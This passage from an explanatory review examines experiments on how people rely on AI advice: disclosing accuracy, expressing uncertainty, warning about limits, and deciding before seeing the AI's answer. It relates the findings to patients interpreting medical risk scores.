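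Participants who had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most knew little about the subjects, so their doubts were not a good guide to when the model was wrong. A patient with no medical training may be in the same position when she doubts a risk score.

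### Stating how accurate the system is

Telling people the measured accuracy is the most direct remedy, and there is some evidence that it works. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with help from AI systems of different quality. Those who knew a system's accuracy improved on their own first judgements overall, while the others had no significant gain. When relying on the AI made uninformed people less accurate, informed people relied on it less and avoided the loss. Knowing the accuracy therefore affected how correctly people relied on the AI, not just how much they trusted it.

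Telling people how accurate an AI is isn't always enough to make them use its good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants learned that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8% when those answers came with an explanation. Anyone who knew both their own accuracy and the AI's should have accepted nearly all its answers. Participants may not have known how poorly they were doing, since the AI's stated accuracy didn't tell them their own.

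*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* also reports that being told an AI is accurate increases people's reliance on it less than experiencing its correct recommendations directly. People can't get that experience with a ten-year risk score, so published test results may be the best substitute they have. However, these experiments used a single percentage for how often the AI was right, so it is less clear how patients would respond to calibration results or whether they would understand an AUC.

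### Showing uncertainty

People can't tell from a stated average accuracy which predictions to doubt, but they might be able to from a measure of uncertainty for each prediction. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the language models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People rated the less certain answers as less likely to be correct. When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's ratings were closer to the model's real accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

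But the people who answered the questions themselves did no better. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. This may matter less for a patient, because she can respond to a doubtful score by asking for another test.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a larger experiment, had similarly mixed results. In it, 400 people solved logic problems or estimated quantities from pictures, then answered again after receiving advice from a language model. Highlighting uncertainty in the advice, adding a disclaimer or leaving the model's answer implicit reduced overreliance but generally did not improve people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In some situations, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

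Overreliance can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose a warning makes Omar follow only half of the AI's advice, still without regard to whether it is right. He now accepts 15 pieces of wrong advice instead of 21, but he also rejects 35 pieces of right advice instead of 21, so his correct decisions fall from 58 to 50. Researchers who counted only the wrong advice he accepted would conclude that the warning had worked.

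Professionals say they want to see a model's uncertainty. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model that predicts which treatment a patient needs. Charts of the model's uncertainty helped the psychologists trust it, partly because they expected such decisions to be ambiguous. They also sensibly asked for continuing data on how well the model performed. But the study did not measure whether they would follow the model more often when it was right.

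### Disclosing limits

In the skin-lesion experiment, a warning about the system's weaknesses seems to have made people less cautious. People who saw how blurring or rotation could change a prediction gave single predictions an average trust rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among people who had seen no examples. They also estimated the accuracy about six points higher.

Perhaps they found the developers' honesty reassuring, but the warning may not have been the cause, because they had also seen two example predictions. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning did not differ significantly from either of these groups. The warning had no clear effect on general trust once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their existing attitudes to AI. Participants also made no decisions based on the predictions, so the experiment can't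 show whether anyone relied on the AI more wisely.

In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked people whether short news items were true, before and after they saw an AI's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, their final answers matched it about 61% of the time, with or without an ordinary explanation. People agreed with wrong verdicts less often when the explanation came in stages with a note about its limits. But people in that group may also have made less use of correct verdicts, and the statistical evidence for either difference was limited.

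A general warning such as "This AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every prediction, so it doesn't help people choose which ones to reject. A more specific limit can help. For example, QRISK's exclusion of people already on statins gives everyone else no reason to doubt their scores.

### Asking for the user's own estimate first

People who decide for themselves before seeing an AI's advice should be less likely to accept it without thinking, and earlier experiments gave this idea some support. Spillner and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and co-workers in which deciding first reduced overreliance, and another in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with an AI less often.

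In their own experiment, Spillner and colleagues got the opposite result. They randomly assigned 146 of their 298 participants to judge each student before seeing the AI's prediction, while the rest saw the prediction immediately. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high among those who decided first. Deciding first had no overall effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI, so reliance again differed without a matching difference in reported trust.

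Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to a second opinion. Deciding first may also have shown some of them how hard the task was. The AI was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for their first decisions, so it was often sensible to defer to it. The result also depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and deciding first might have helped if those predictions had been about four other students.

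This remedy works differently for a risk score. A patient asked to guess her risk may have little to base a number on, and in the cancer studies many people guessed far too high. If she guesses 25% and the calculator then gives her 1%, her guess may make the score harder to believe. The guess could still help her doctor, who would know from it that the result needs explaining.
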